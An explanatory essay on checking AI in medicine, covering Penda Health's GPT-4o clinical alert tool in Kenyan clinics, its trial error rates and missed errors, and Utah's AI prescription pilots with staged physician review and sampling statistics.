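Whenever a clinical officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reads the record so far. Its prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of what counts as a serious problem. A green tick means it flagged no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

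One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a sign of a heart defect in an infant who "would have just gone home" without it. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its verdicts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians then used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

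Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, the physicians found fault with the treatment in almost half of the visits.

The study also shows how often the physicians found an error after each final verdict:

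| Part of the visit | Errors after green | Errors after yellow | Errors after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests ordered | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

If green counts as acceptance, the first column of figures gives the selective error. About one in five accepted diagnoses and one in three accepted treatment plans had a significant error. The colours gave no useful information about the choice of tests.

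Korom and colleagues don't give a false acceptance rate, but the number of visits that ended in each colour can be roughly estimated from the widths of their confidence intervals. By that estimate, the tool gave a green tick to about 28% of the wrong diagnoses and 48% of the acceptable ones. It was stricter about treatment plans, giving a green tick to about 11% of the wrong ones and 25% of the acceptable ones. Nearly two thirds of the wrong plans ended in yellow, so whether the tool helped depended on whether the clinician opened the message.

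These estimates use the final colour, after clinicians had fixed some of the problems the tool flagged. The false acceptance rate on their first drafts was probably lower. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment), so another physician might not have counted some of the errors found after a green tick.

### Correct alerts that changed nothing

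When a verifier catches an error, it helps only if the clinician acts on the warning. In the study's first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians in shadow mode, who could not see them. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert remaining.

Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with others'. The share of visits that ended with a red verdict fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Some of this improvement may have come from clinicians writing notes that met the model's criteria. The drop in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did, and Korom and colleagues suggest that notes written for one language model may also get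 better ratings from another.

During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

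Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so a modest benefit is still possible. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

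The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Nobody coached or ranked clinicians on their use of the tool during the trial, which may be one reason the tool had less effect than in the earlier study. Patients' recovery also depends on many things besides a clinician's decisions, and most patients in primary care get better anyway.

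### Whether approval makes clinicians less careful

Suppose a clinician working alone catches 60% of a model's wrong answers, so 40% get through. The clinic then adds a verifier, and the clinician corrects every wrong answer the verifier rejects. The table shows how many wrong answers get through, depending on how the clinician treats the answers the verifier accepts.

| Verifier's false acceptance rate | Clinician reads accepted answers as carefully as before | Clinician stops reading accepted answers |
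|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 30% |
| 71% (as in the medical image tests) | 28% | 71% |

The stricter verifier is better than none, even if the clinician trusts it completely. The lenient one does harm if the clinician catches fewer than about 44% of the wrong answers it accepts. The real figures are probably worse, because mistakes that a verifier misses may also be harder for people to spot.

Neither Penda study measured whether clinicians checked less after a green tick, so the evidence is only indirect. Early versions of the tool showed nothing when there was no alert, and clinicians waited in case one was coming, so Penda added the tick. Clinicians evidently treat it as a signal to move on. One wrote that the tool "helps one know when they are on the right track".

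Other evidence suggests that clinicians learned from the tool instead of relying on it. The share of visits in which the model first rated some part of the record red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. But this measure leaves out the mistakes that the tool misses, which are the ones a false sense of security would affect. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills.

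Penda could use shadow mode to test whether approval makes clinicians less careful. It could hide the green tick in a random half of the visits that qualify for one, then have physicians rate both halves to see whether clinicians made more errors in the rest of the visit when they had seen the tick.

### Errors that nobody sees

False rejections are easy to notice because each one interrupts a clinician who knows the patient. During testing, Penda saw at once that the model raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, and it chose a more lenient threshold. No clinician complains about an alert that should have appeared and didn't. A clinic that adjusts its verifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient, without seeing the additional errors the verifier then misses.

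Users' ratings have the same limitation. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the AI Consult responses they rated, but a thumbs-up for a green tick is weak evidence that the decision was right, because a clinician who had noticed a mistake would have fixed it.

Waiting for reports of harm doesn't solve the problem either. In more than 20,000 visits with the tool, Penda's safety reports included three cases where it had failed to warn of a problem: a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. Physicians who read a random sample of visits found a diagnostic error after about one in five green ticks. Most of those errors were probably less serious than the three reported ones, and some were debatable, but the reports clearly captured only a tiny fraction of the errors the tool missed.

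The trial's safety review has a similar gap. It covered only red alerts, so it shows how good the tool's rejections were but gives no error rate for its acceptances. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the tool's verdicts and the panel's ratings of 2,000 visits, which should let other researchers estimate how often a green tick was wrong.

To measure the false acceptance rate in live use, a clinic has to pay someone to review a random sample of accepted answers, even though they look fine. It also has to count the wrong answers that the verifier rejected.

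### Utah's staged review

In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (October 5, 2026) reported that Utah would let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

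In this pilot, the AI writes the candidate answers and a physician verifies them. During the first stage, the patient gets nothing until the physician approves the answer. From the 101st patient on, a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has started the treatment. This risk is easier to justify for acne cream than for most drugs because a mistake does little harm.

The more prescriptions a review covers, the rarer the errors it can detect. The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every error and that prescriptions are independent. The weekly sample of 20 is hypothetical.

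| Prescriptions reviewed | Highest error rate still plausible if the reviewer finds none (95% confidence) | Chance of finding at least one error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one week's sample) | 13.9% | 18% |
| 100 (end of the first stage) | 3.0% | 63% |
| 500 (end of the second stage) | 0.6% | 99% |

If no errors were found in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the rate were 1%, a reviewing physician who caught only 70% of errors would have about a 50% chance of noticing any in those 100 patients.

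The weekly samples of 20 prescriptions are better for catching a sudden rise in errors than for proving that errors are rare. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, one week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, and three weeks of samples would have a 95% chance. At an error rate of 1%, it would take about 15 weeks of samples to reach a 95% chance.

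A verifier model could choose which prescriptions physicians review, since a targeted sample would probably contain more errors than a random one. But some of the sample would still have to be random, to catch errors the model had accepted.

An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to decide whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

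If we treat the AI as a verifier, a physician would have handled about one in 11 of the renewals it accepted differently. By the cost rule, releasing all of these renewals without review makes sense only if a wrong renewal is less than about ten times as bad as a needless review. However, the sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, who could have been too lenient or too strict. The state has started an independent review.

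During this first phase, physicians review every recommendation, and the AI can't start new prescriptions, according to a state letter that TechTarget quotes. The plan for later phases is less clear. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%.

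The pilot covers 192 drugs, so it matters whether physicians review 250 renewals in each class or 250 in total. If they found no errors in 250 renewals of one class, they could be confident that fewer than 1.2% of renewals in that class were wrong. If the 250 were spread over every class, some classes might have only a handful of reviews, and a dangerous mistake with one kind of drug could easily go unnoticed.

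### Who has to check the checker

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An ethics committee, local and national authorities and an independent safety board still oversaw the trial, but they were concerned with the research. After a trial ends, it is largely up to the clinics that use the tool to find the errors it misses.

The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to exclude its liability for medical harm that the AI's output causes. The company can change its safety protocol only if all parties agree in writing, and the contract provides for outside auditors approved by the state. It also states that Utah's permission is not an endorsement.

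Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has criticised the Doctronic contract for being unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure patients.

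Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Once physicians stop approving each decision, the random samples will be the main way to learn how many wrong decisions reach patients.
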